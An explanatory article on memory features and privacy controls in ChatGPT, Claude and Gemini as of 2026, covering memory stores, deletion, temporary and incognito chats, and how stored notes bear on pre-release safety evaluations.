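# Memory controls in commercial AI assistants since 2024

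## What does it mean for an AI assistant to remember, and what is a memory control?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are consumer products that run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model alone retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Since 2024, the companies have added features that store information across conversations, such as a name, a dietary habit, the state of a project or a summary of months of chats. They have also added ways for users to turn these features off, hold a conversation that the assistant will not draw on later, and delete what the product has stored.

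Persistent memory is information that a product stores outside the model and can give back to it in later conversations. A memory control is any setting or action that determines what persistent memory the product writes, reads or deletes, and how long the product keeps it.

### Weights, context window and persistent memory

A language model's knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training the model on a large body of text. Developers can later adjust the weights by fine-tuning, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as "further training" of a model that has already gone through its main training. Both are expensive, so the weights stay fixed between training runs. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that improve through stored notes, explains that a model with fixed weights can approach a new task using only what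 those weights encode and what fits in its context window.

The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic likens it to a "working memory" in *Context windows*, a page for developers. An assistant can follow a conversation because the earlier messages are still in the window when the next one arrives, but a new conversation starts without them.

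Persistent memory is part of the product, not the model. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation at OpenAI, compared the first version of ChatGPT's memory to a personalised notebook, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). The comparison is a good one if we add that the product has to copy a stored line into the context window before the model can use it. OpenAI tells users on its help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* that relevant information from past conversations "may be added to new ones". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, had guessed that ChatGPT searched old chats when it needed them. In May 2025, after reading an investigation by Johann Rehberger, he concluded that the product instead kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the context at the start of every new chat.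 Current systems are more varied, but the stored text still has to be added to the context window.

### One remark, from writing to reading

Suppose a user planning a dinner party in March types "I am vegetarian". The remark stays in the context window for the rest of that conversation, and the assistant takes it into account in its suggestions. For the remark to affect a new conversation in April, the product has to write it down, store it, select it and read it back.

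An assistant can write memories in more than one way. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, explains that the company's early system wrote separate items, called saved memories, during the conversation, and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. A later system works through many chats in the background and writes a running description of the user, called a synthesised memory. The bare remark about diet might fail to trigger the early system and still end up in the description. Whichever system wrote it, the product now stores a line saying, in some form, that the user is vegetarian. The March chat also stays in the history, so the information is stored in two places.

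In April the user opens a new conversation and asks for quick dinner ideas. The product has to select the stored information that is relevant. According to OpenAI's main help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of October 2026, ChatGPT looks for past context when this is likely to improve the answer, rather than searching the history for every response. If the selection works, the line about diet goes into the context window with the question, and the model produces recipes without meat. OpenAI uses a very similar test, in which a vegetarian user asks for meal suggestions and evaluators check whether the options are suitable.

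The weights have not changed between March and April. If the product withholds the stored line, the same model may well suggest chicken. If the user types the line in again by hand, it has much the same effect as the memory had. *Memento-Skills* puts this in a formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M_t) = \sum_{c \in M_t} \mu(c \mid s, M_t)\; p_{\text{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the request for dinner ideas), $a$ is a possible response, $M_t$ is the store of notes at time $t$, and $c$ is one note in it. The factor $\mu$ is the probability that the system picks note $c$ for this request, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ is the probability that the model responds with $a$ given the request and the note. Only $p_{\text{LLM}}$ belongs to the model, and it stays fixed, but the behaviour of the whole system, $\pi$, changes because the store changes. Once $M_t$ contains the line about diet and $\mu$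 picks it reliably for questions about food, a chicken recipe becomes very unlikely.

The remark could also reach the model's weights. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user turns this off in a separate setting. Any effect would come through later training, and the assistant does not rely on that training to recall in April what the user eats.

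### The four things a control can act on

The user may later regret the remark, perhaps because someone else in the household uses the account. A memory control can change what the assistant saves, which saved information it uses, what it deletes, or how long it keeps the information. A switch marked "off" usually affects only some of these.

A control on writing keeps new information out of the store. If the user mentioned a nut allergy in May, the product would not record it, but the line from March would still be there and the assistant could go on using it. For example, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, but the user can choose before starting one whether it may use existing memories.

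A control on reading keeps stored text out of the context window. The assistant suggests chicken recipes again, as if it had forgotten the user's diet, but the line about diet may still be in the store. OpenAI tells users that turning saved memory off deletes nothing that ChatGPT has already remembered. Turning Memory off doesn't delete past chats either, and if the user later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. A remark made once in March could therefore come back the following winter. An option called "Don't mention this again" makes references to a subject less often but leaves the source in place.

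Deletion removes one copy of a remembered fact, but the assistant holds several. Deleting the March chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it, and deleting the saved memory leaves the remark in the chat. OpenAI advises users to delete both, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps too. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that a request to forget a fact has to reach every summary, index entry and stored procedure that the system derived from it. Researchers have studied forgetting less than recall. Of the 435 works the survey classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it, and only 27 with rollback, the repair of decisions that a bad record had already influenced. Even after a memory is deleted, the assistant can save it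 again the next time the user mentions tofu if writing is still on.

The last kind of control sets retention time, which is how long a copy exists before the provider deletes it, or how long it remains after the user deletes it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging, though the deleted memories no longer personalise answers. A shorter period would remove these copies sooner, but it would not stop the assistant from writing a new note about the user's diet or reading one that is still active.

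A single setting can control both whether an assistant uses remembered information and whether that information is deleted. When a user turns off ChatGPT's "Reference chat history", ChatGPT stops drawing on past conversations, and OpenAI schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. The original chats and saved memories remain.

### Accumulated capability and the inability argument

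A note about a user's diet makes an assistant more convenient, but other notes can make it more capable. If an assistant and a user spend an afternoon working out how to export records from difficult accounting software, and the product stores the steps that worked, the assistant may later do in a minute what it could not do before. Stored methods like this are procedural memory, as opposed to stored facts. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the same mechanism in research systems, where records of successful attempts become strategies and procedures that an agent can reuse. Accumulated capability is what stored state lets a deployed assistant do that it could not do when first released.

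An experiment shows that this can happen with a fixed model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave models four attempts at each of 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank. Without memory, the open-weights model Mistral Large never solved 84 of them, although it could search about 700 policy documents. The researchers then let it write a short rule after each attempt and search those rules on later attempts. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, it solved 22 of the 84 at least once. The gain is real but easy to overstate, because the model repeated the same tasks after being shown the answers. The researchers also work for the company whose memory software they tested. More notes do not always help. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an agent that accumulated lessons without merging or correcting them improved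 at first but later did worse than one with no memory.

Accumulated capability matters for safety because of how developers argue that a model is fit for release. In an inability argument, they claim that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do a given dangerous thing, such as help someone build a biological weapon. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways users or the system itself could cause the harm. It then designs substitute tasks that are easier to test safely, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the listed plans. The system has to fail these tasks even after the testers have fine-tuned it to succeed, and the testers need grounds for believing that fine-tuning would have brought the ability out. The red team must also be about as inventive as real attackers.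 Finally, the systems must remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window".

Companies have used this kind of argument. According to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic relied mainly on evidence that its models lacked certain dangerous capabilities before any safeguards, while Google put more weight on how often its finished models refused.

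Memory matters to the condition about time. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a system that continues training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it had not known towards a weapon. In their example the model's weights change, but a product could instead store notes from the same conversations for the model to read later, without any training. Tablan and colleagues list a new round of evaluation and safety checks among the burdens of every weight update, whereas saving a note does not normally trigger one. Testing the model with an empty store therefore reveals little about how it will behave after a year of saved notes.

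How much stored notes could change a test result depends on the test. If the model failed even after fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, notes that contain no more than those demonstrations should not change the result much. But notes could hold information the testers never had, such as a specialist's unpublished tricks or a long record of what failed. Clymer and colleagues recommend monitoring capabilities after release, or showing a margin of safety wide enough to absorb later gains. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines such a margin, with room for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolding (the software around a model) and for some additional training. Once the system has used up the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. Gains from stored notes could count towards the same margin, though someone would have to measure them.

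Two surveys from June 2026 make stronger claims about agents. Ding and colleagues argue that designers could check an agent one task at a time only because it reset after each task, and that this approach fails once stored state can shape or authorise later actions. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that safety guarantees from evaluation do not transfer reliably to deployment, mainly because self-evolving agents combine and refine tools in more ways than anyone can test beforehand. That reason applies much more to an agent that writes its own procedures than to a chat assistant that remembers preferences.

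OpenAI's first memory controls were privacy and personalisation settings. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 13 February 2024) presents memory as a way to save users from repeating themselves. It describes the off switch and the deletion of single memories under the heading "You're in control", and temporary chat as a way to talk without memory. On privacy and safety, it discusses bias, what type of information ChatGPT should remember, and sensitive details such as health, which OpenAI wanted ChatGPT not to store unless the user asked. OpenAI did not claim that the controls would limit what the assistant could learn to do, and it told users that the memory "will get better the more you use it".

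## What do ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants keep between conversations?

The memory that OpenAI announced in February 2024 was a list of short notes. By late 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each had several memory stores, which differ in who writes them. Users type some of the text, the model adds notes during chats, and a background process may write a profile from months of old conversations. A setting often controls only one of these stores. Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok have also had memory features since 2025.

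### ChatGPT: first notes, then a profile

In April 2024, OpenAI launched saved memories, a list of short entries that ChatGPT adds on request or when a detail looks useful. On some plans and platforms, users can search and sort the list or view earlier versions of it. The list is easy to check, but it missed details that nobody flagged, and OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026 that entries became outdated. For example, a note about an upcoming trip in July is wrong by August unless someone corrects it.

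In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past chats as well as its list of saved memories, through a setting called "Reference chat history". OpenAI calls the background process that writes this synthesised memory "dreaming". According to OpenAI's help page, as of October 2026, this memory has no separate storage limit, and its contents can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. According to the same page, turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history", but users can turn off the chat history and keep saved memories. ChatGPT used both the list and dreaming for about a year because dreaming was not yet good enough to work without the list.

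A new version of ChatGPT's memory arrived on 4 June 2026, first for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. It has since reached more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian news report from October 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a bulleted list. ChatGPT also updates the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, a line about going to Singapore in July becomes a line about having gone there in July 2026. Users can switch back to the older list in the settings if their account has the option.

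The new version also extends this background profiling beyond paying users. OpenAI reported that it had cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, and that this made a release on free accounts practical. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* points out that those accounts had never had dreaming before. According to Kosmo, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at around 1.2 billion in late September 2026, though not all of them have memory on.

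According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can also personalise answers using custom instructions (standing guidance the user writes), files in the user's Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. An inbox is an unusual form of memory because other people wrote most of it and the user may never have mentioned its contents to ChatGPT. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may add remembered details to the query, such as a location or dietary preference when looking for restaurants.

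Two features let users see what ChatGPT remembers. The memory summary is a page with the highlights of what it has gathered, which users can correct by typing a correction or highlighting a passage to change. Sources, which OpenAI released earlier alongside its GPT-5.5 Instant model, appears below some answers. It lists the past chats, saved memories, instructions, files or emails that contributed to the personalisation, and users can mark each as relevant or not. Unlike the summary, Sources links a particular answer to the stored text that helped shape it. Conversations shared by link do not include the list of Sources.

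OpenAI's help page is less clear about defaults than its competitors' pages. It gives a default only for two products aimed at regulated organisations, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT Enterprise with Regulated Workspace. In both, the new memory is off by default and an administrator has to make it available. For personal accounts, the page describes what happens when memory is on but does not state whether it is on by default.

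### OpenAI's scores for the three systems

OpenAI tested the new memory against the two earlier systems for Plus and Pro users: saved memories alone (2024), and saved memories with the first version of dreaming (2025). The Decoder and technology reporter Arora (2026), of the Indian site Techlusive, report the values from these tests.

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts about the user | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
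| Following preferences | see below | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying correct as time passes | not reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder reports that the score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, but doesn't name the starting year. Arora gives 55.3% for the previous system, so 31.4% is probably the 2024 score.

The recall test uses prompts that ChatGPT can answer well only if it has a fact about the user. In OpenAI's illustration, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the camera can control the flash automatically. With memory, ChatGPT names a trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash, while without it, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts fit together. An answer earns credit if it uses the relevant facts correctly.

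The preference test checks whether the answer respects the user's preferences, which OpenAI defines to include instructions about how to respond, personal constraints such as being vegetarian, and facts that imply a preference, such as living near San Francisco. The time test uses questions whose correct answer has changed since the user last spoke. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore wants takeaway tonight, but a stale memory leads the assistant to list places open in Singapore at five in the morning.

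Most of the improvement in recall seems to have come with the first version of dreaming. Recall rose by 26 points from 2024 to 2025 and by 15 points from 2025 to 2026. The new version made its largest gain, 23 points, on time-sensitive prompts, which fits OpenAI's stated aim of dealing with stale memories. It still failed about one recall prompt in six, one time-sensitive prompt in four, and a slightly larger share of the preference prompts.

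These are OpenAI's figures for its own product, and nobody outside the company has reproduced them. The text of the announcement does not give the number of prompts, the grading method, or whether the same language model answered in all three years. If a newer model answered in 2026, some of the gain could come from its better use of the same notes. The tests also reward ChatGPT for using memory and barely measure whether it can leave memory out. The second test may catch some unwanted reminders, since a user's request not to bring up a certain person counts as a preference, but none of the three tests checks what happens after a user turns memory off.

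### Claude: from a daily summary to separate topics

Anthropic first let Claude search old chats when a user asked in August 2025, then added a memory that works without a request on 11 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans got the automatic memory first. In *Bringing memory to teams at work*, Anthropic described it as a tool for keeping track of a team's processes, clients and priorities, and said it would keep testing memory before expanding it. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans got it on 23 October, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

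This first version was a synthesised memory, a summary of the main points from the user's chats outside projects. The product updated the summary every 24 hours and used it as context for every new conversation outside a project. If a deadline moved on Tuesday morning, the summary might not include the new date until Wednesday, unless the user told Claude to update it.

In 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with topics that Claude saves during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes them as short files that the user can open, edit or delete one at a time. Claude can save a topic without being asked, so a new deadline mentioned in one chat can be available in the next. Anthropic's undated help page, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, offered an export of the old memory until 9 September 2026, so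 the change began before then. The page still describes the daily summary for Enterprise customers who have it.

Within months of each other, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from separate notes written during the chat to a profile written in the background, and Anthropic moved Claude from a background summary to separate notes. Both companies presented the change as a way to keep memory up to date. Neither has published a comparison with the other's design, so it is hard to say which remembers better. Separate notes give users more control, since they can see where a fact is stored and delete it without affecting the rest. A background profile can connect remarks made months apart, which a model that saves notes one chat at a time may miss.

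Anthropic also prevents Claude, by default, from storing information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can change this by turning on "Include sensitive topics in memory", and the announcement gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will then remember. Claude saves only sensitive details mentioned after the setting is turned on, and shows a notice each time it saves one. It never saves a few categories, even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

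ChatGPT and Gemini are more permissive than Claude about sensitive information. OpenAI tells users that sensitive information they share with ChatGPT can appear in memory, and advises using an unpersonalised temporary chat for conversations that should not draw on memory or be saved to it. Google says Gemini may use sensitive information from chats for personalisation when memory is on. Anthropic's filter can leave out only the sensitive remarks it detects, and the company gives no error rate for detection.

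In Claude, each project (a workspace for related chats) has its own memory and summary, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. Anthropic described this separation in 2025 as a safety guardrail that stops confidential discussions from mixing with general work. OpenAI has a comparable option, project-only memory, which prevents chats inside and outside a project from referring to each other. Its help page describes the option for members of regulated workspaces who use the new memory.

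Chat search, available on Claude's paid plans, finds relevant passages in a user's old chats and places them in the context window with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It adds no new notes. If a user asks what they discussed about a supplier in spring, Claude shows the search in the conversation and links its answer to the chats it used. Within a project, it searches only that project's chats; elsewhere, it searches only chats outside projects. Chat search is on by default once an account has it, and users can turn it off separately from memory.

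Since the 2026 change, Claude Cowork has used the same memory as the chat assistant. Users give Cowork whole tasks, such as preparing a budget or a slide deck. It uses memory only when it runs in the cloud, not on the user's own computer. In Anthropic's example, a user explains once in chat how the team defines its metrics, and Cowork applies those definitions in every later quarterly review. This is a modest case of procedural memory, because an explanation stored from a conversation later shapes how an agent does its work.

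Memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users. On Team and Enterprise plans, it is off until an owner enables it for the organisation.

### Gemini: saved chats and what Google infers from them

Gemini got cross-chat memory for paying subscribers in February 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*. Users can also add entries by typing them in or by asking Gemini to save a detail during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains. Google now calls these entries "Instructions for Gemini" in most places, and they stay until the user deletes them.

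In August 2025 Google went further, adding a setting that lets Gemini learn from past conversations in general. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* says that the setting is "on by default". In its example, a user who has chatted about a comic book later asks for a birthday party theme, and Gemini might suggest one based on the user's favourite character. The setting was first available only with Gemini 2.5 Pro in selected countries. 9to5Google (2026) reported that by February 2026 it was reaching free users around the world, except in Europe.

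Google has renamed Gemini's past-chats setting several times, which makes older instructions hard to follow. The setting was first called "Your past chats with Gemini" and appeared on a page named "Personal context". Google then put its personalisation features under the brand Personal Intelligence, and the setting became "Past Gemini chats", according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. In March 2026 Google started calling it "Memory" in its privacy notice. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, dated that change to the 21st.

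Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes two layers in Google's design. The first, "Keep activity", controls whether the user's Google Account keeps a lasting record of chats, and is on by default for adults with personal accounts. The second, Memory, builds a profile from those saved chats, so it cannot work without Keep activity. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, with explanations updated on 26 October 2026, calls the output "personalised insights". For people under European Union or United Kingdom data protection law, the notice names consent as Google's legal basis for Memory, so the August 2025 default may not apply everywhere.

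If the user opts in, Gemini can also read from their other Google services, which hold far more information than users would typically type into a chat. According to Google's help page on Personal Intelligence, as of March 2026 these services included Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, Search and YouTube, and the feature was available only to adults in the United States who had a paid plan and used Gemini in English. To connect Photos, the user must first turn on face grouping, select their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations.

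The same help page describes a switch that turns Personal Intelligence off for one chat. Gemini then stops drawing on past chats, instructions and connected apps in that chat, but the chat is not private, because Gemini still saves it and can use it to personalise later ones.

For most of this period, Gemini users could not see the profile. Some complained on Google's developer forum that they could not edit or delete single memories, according to The Free Press Journal. In November 2026, Google began to roll out a memory summary, a bulleted list of the main details sorted into categories such as career and interests. Users can rewrite a line by hand or ask Gemini to change it. Gemini also keeps a memory history of the edits and when the user made them.

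Google officially offers Gemini's Memory summary to adults in the United States on a paid plan. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it also worked on a free account outside the country, in desktop and mobile browsers but not in the Gemini app. Such announcements are a rough guide to what a given account can do.

Gemini also stores data from the tasks users assign it, which has little to do with personal facts. For these tasks, it may use a remote browser and a remote computer that Google provides. The browser handles cookies containing login information for websites, and Gemini saves and runs text files, code and other task material on the computer. Google says these data help Gemini use the remote browser and computer in later chats. Gemini also draws on schedules and on skills, which are instructions the user provides. Working code kept from an earlier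 task comes closer to accumulated capability than a note about a pet's name does, but Google does not report how often Gemini reuses such files or how much they help. The files have their own settings page, separate from the memory summary, and are available only while Keep activity is on.

### Moving memories from one assistant to another

Users can move some of this material between companies' assistants. VentureBeat reported that when Claude's memory launched in September 2025, users could download it project by project and take it to ChatGPT or Gemini. Importing into Claude was experimental then, and Anthropic's 2026 help page still labels the transfer feature experimental. Gemini accepts both memories and whole chat histories from other assistants. Google saves this imported data with the user's Gemini activity and may use it to improve its services, including by training its models.

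An import makes a copy, so the original stays with the old provider until the user deletes it there, and the new provider handles the copy under its own rules. It also lets a new assistant start with years of context, so the age of an account is a poor measure of how much the assistant has accumulated.

### What the summary leaves out

All three products now have a page where users can read what the assistant has remembered, but these pages don't list everything that can reach the context window. OpenAI says its summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. The Sources feature also may not show every factor that shaped an answer. ChatGPT may therefore have access to information about a user's illness even if the summary doesn't mention it.

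Anthropic makes a stronger promise, stating on its help page that the list of topics contains everything Claude remembers. This is at least plausible for memory in the narrow sense, because each topic is a separate file. The list does not cover chat search, however. If the user has search on, Claude can still retrieve a passage from last year that never became a topic, although it then shows that it has searched and cites the chat. Gemini's summary covers the major details of the profile, while connected apps and the files from tasks have their own settings.

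The gaps matter for safety testing as well as for privacy. A tester checking what an assistant can do after a year of use would need the memory stores themselves, because the summary could leave out the material that changed its abilities.

The table lists the main memory stores as of October and November 2026. The information comes from the help pages and privacy notices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, except for launch dates and Gemini's defaults, which come from the announcements and reports above.

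| Store | Introduced | Who writes it | Default | What the user can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: saved memories | April 2024 | ChatGPT, on request or by itself | Not stated for personal accounts | The list of entries |
| ChatGPT: memory from past chats (dreaming) | April 2025; new version June 2026 | A background process | Not stated for personal accounts; new version off in healthcare and regulated workspaces | A high-level summary; Sources under some answers |
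| ChatGPT: Library files and connected apps | Varies by plan and region | The user and other people | Varies by plan and region | The files and apps; Sources under some answers |
| Claude: memory | September 2025 as a daily summary; separate topics since 2026 | Claude, during the chat | On for Free, Pro and Max; off for Team and Enterprise | Every topic file |
| Claude: chat search | August 2025 | Nobody; it searches existing chats | On, for paid plans | The search and links to the chats |
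| Gemini: instructions | By 2025, as "Saved info" | The user, or Gemini on request | Empty until the user adds something | The saved entries |
| Gemini: Memory from past chats | February 2025 for subscribers; broader version August 2025 | Gemini, from saved chats | On at the August 2025 launch | A summary and a history of edits, officially for US subscribers |
| Gemini: connected Google apps | Personal Intelligence, by March 2026 | The user, other people and Google's services | Off until the user opts in | The apps and their connection settings |
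| Gemini: files and code from tasks | By October 2026 | Gemini, while doing a task | Available only with Keep activity on | Task settings |

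## What do temporary and incognito chats switch off?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each offer a kind of chat that stays out of the user's history and adds nothing to memory. OpenAI and Google call it a temporary chat, and Anthropic calls it an incognito chat. "Private mode" here refers to both. Each company still keeps a safety copy of the conversation for a limited time after the user closes it. The assistant does not use this copy to personalise later answers, but the company can use it for purposes such as investigating abuse.

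The table below draws on OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* (as of November 2026), Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* (undated), and Google's privacy notice with its explanations of 26 October 2026. ChatGPT has two rows because users choose between two versions before sending the first message.

| Private mode | Reads existing memory? | Writes new memory? | Appears in history? | Feeds training? | Leaves a safety copy? |
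|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Unpersonalized | No, nor custom instructions or plugins | No, unless the user saves the chat | No, unless the user saves the chat | No, unless the user saves the chat | Yes, for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Personalized | Yes, and custom instructions and plugins | No, unless the user saves the chat | No, unless the user saves the chat | No, unless the user saves the chat | Yes, for up to 30 days |
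| Claude incognito chat | No, but it can read profile preferences and styles | No | No | No | Yes, for 30 days, or longer under an organisation's policy |
| Gemini temporary chat | No | No | No | No | Yes, for 72 hours |

### ChatGPT: from a blank slate to a choice

When temporary chat arrived in 2024, Carl Franzen tried it for VentureBeat and found that it did not seem to have access to his stored memories, so a user who needed them would have to type them in again. The opening screen warned that OpenAI might keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days, and that period is the same today.

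Mynavi News' *ChatGPTの一時チャットがアップデート、返信のパーソナライズに対応* (2026), a Japanese report from January, quotes OpenAI's guidance at the time that ChatGPT had no access to memory in a temporary chat but still followed custom instructions if the user had turned them on. If those instructions mentioned an illness, ChatGPT would still have that information in every temporary chat. The report also describes a new option, "Personalize replies", spotted early in a screenshot that a user had posted on X.

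OpenAI released the finished feature on 27 August 2026, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. A Personalized temporary chat can read the user's memories, custom instructions and plugins (connections to other apps and tools), but it writes nothing back. The vegetarian from the earlier example could use one to get recipes for a surprise dinner that suit the diet, without the dinner appearing in the history. An Unpersonalized chat uses none of the three, which makes it stricter than the temporary chat it replaced. Users cannot change their choice once the conversation has started, and account or workspace restrictions override it.

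Sources differ on whether ChatGPT's temporary chats are personalised by default. In the August release notes, OpenAI stated that they are not. Two days later, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT* (2026) confirmed this and quoted an OpenAI help page that said the same. Notebookcheck also found the new menu on a free account in Germany, although OpenAI had named only the Plus, Pro and Business plans. The current help page no longer states a default. It says users can "turn personalization off" before the conversation begins, which suggests that personalisation starts on. But the page also mentions an "Unpersonalized menu" on mobile, which fits the August default better, and Exame's *Chat temporário do ChatGPT* (2026), a Brazilian article from 4 November, still gives the unpersonalised version as the default. The unpersonalised version therefore remains the more likely default. Checking the label before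 typing is worthwhile because users cannot switch after the first message.

The August release also let users turn a temporary chat into a regular one by saving it. Suppose a user opens an Unpersonalized chat about a lump on their neck, gets a list of questions for the doctor, and saves the chat to keep the list. The whole conversation then appears in their history. If Memory is on, ChatGPT may draw on it in later answers, and OpenAI may use it to improve its models if the account's settings allow that. Some uploaded files, such as a hospital letter, may also go into the user's Library. ENTER.CO's *Chat temporal de ChatGPT*, a guide from November 2026, advises readers to check their account settings before they save a chat. The user could also keep the list without saving the chat by copying it into a document.

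Some data from a temporary chat can leave OpenAI's systems. Temporary chats work with GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, and some GPTs send data to outside services. According to OpenAI, each service handles that data under its own privacy policy and may keep it for longer than 30 days.

### Claude and Gemini: fewer choices, fewer features

Claude's incognito chat is simpler than ChatGPT's temporary chat. Claude does not use its existing memory there, add anything to it, or find the conversation when searching old chats. Anthropic does not use the conversation for training either. Users cannot reopen an incognito chat after closing it or convert it into a regular chat. This is less convenient than ChatGPT's version, since users lose any useful answer they do not copy out, but there is no save button they could press by accident and add a private conversation to memory.

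Claude can still read the user's personal preferences and custom styles in an incognito chat. If the preferences mention that the user is a nurse at a small clinic, Claude has that information from the start. ChatGPT's Unpersonalized mode restricts more of this profile information. Anthropic says on its incognito page that an incognito chat can't be searched later, but it doesn't say whether an incognito chat can search the user's older conversations.

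Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. An organisation on the Enterprise plan can set a longer period for its data that also applies to incognito chats, so an employee's incognito chat may be kept much longer than one on a personal account.

Google introduced Gemini's temporary chats in August 2025, in the same update that let Gemini learn from past conversations. Google stores each temporary chat with the user's account for 72 hours, the shortest period of the three assistants. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for replies and keeps the copy available in case of a system failure. It also uses temporary chats to protect itself, its users and the public, sometimes with the help of human reviewers. Google generally keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, so it may keep a reviewed temporary chat for longer than 72 hours.

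Private modes also remove features that have little to do with privacy. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, a temporary chat cannot use connected apps or Gems, which are versions of Gemini that users set up for particular jobs. In the newest version of Claude, an incognito chat cannot create files or run code, and incognito mode is unavailable inside projects. These limits may discourage people who need the missing tools from using private chats. Since June 2026, workplace administrators have also been able to switch off Gemini's temporary chats for their users, according to Google's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026).

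### How this differs from switching memory off

Instead of opening a temporary chat, a user might switch memory off for a while. The assistant then stops using memory to personalise its answers, but the new conversation usually stays in the history, and the assistant may draw on it later.

Anthropic offers this switch for a single chat. Before sending the first message, the user opens a menu next to the message box and turns "Memory" off. In that chat, Claude then does not use memory, add to it, or search past chats. But the chat stays in the history, where Claude can find it later. For example, if a user turns memory off to draft a resignation letter, Claude saves no topic about it, but chat search could bring up the letter when the user later asks what they have discussed about work. An incognito chat would prevent this. Unlike incognito chats, the single-chat switch also works inside projects.

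Claude users can also pause memory for the whole account, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything stored. While memory is paused, Claude keeps its existing topics but doesn't use them, and it doesn't go back over conversations from that period when memory resumes. ChatGPT comes with no such assurance. Once Memory is back on, it may draw on old chats, presumably including those from when Memory was off. A temporary chat is the safer choice for a conversation that should never reach ChatGPT's memory, as long as the user doesn't save it.

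In Gemini, the nearest equivalent is to turn off Keep activity, the setting that saves chats to the Google Account. Google then keeps every new chat for 72 hours, as it does with temporary chats, and does not use new chats to improve its AI models unless the user sends feedback. Google collects feedback together with up to 24 hours of the user's recent chats, including any uploaded files, and specially trained teams review the material. Google may keep what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the account. ENTER.CO reports that OpenAI similarly warns that rating a response may let the company train on the conversation around it, but ENTER.CO does not specify whether this applies to temporary chats.

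Since 20 October 2026, ChatGPT has also had locked chats, which users could easily mistake for a private mode. A locked chat is hidden from the regular history and search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks it with their device. This protects it from someone who picks up the user's phone. It gives much less protection from OpenAI, because retention and training settings stay the same. According to OpenAI, a locked chat can still read regular memory. New messages in it do not personalise other chats while the lock is on, but ChatGPT keeps anything it remembered before the chat was locked, and it may use the full conversation for memory if the user permanently unlocks the chat.

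### Safety summaries

Users cannot turn off one kind of memory. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI states on its temporary chat page that turning off memory and personalisation does not disable such safety features.

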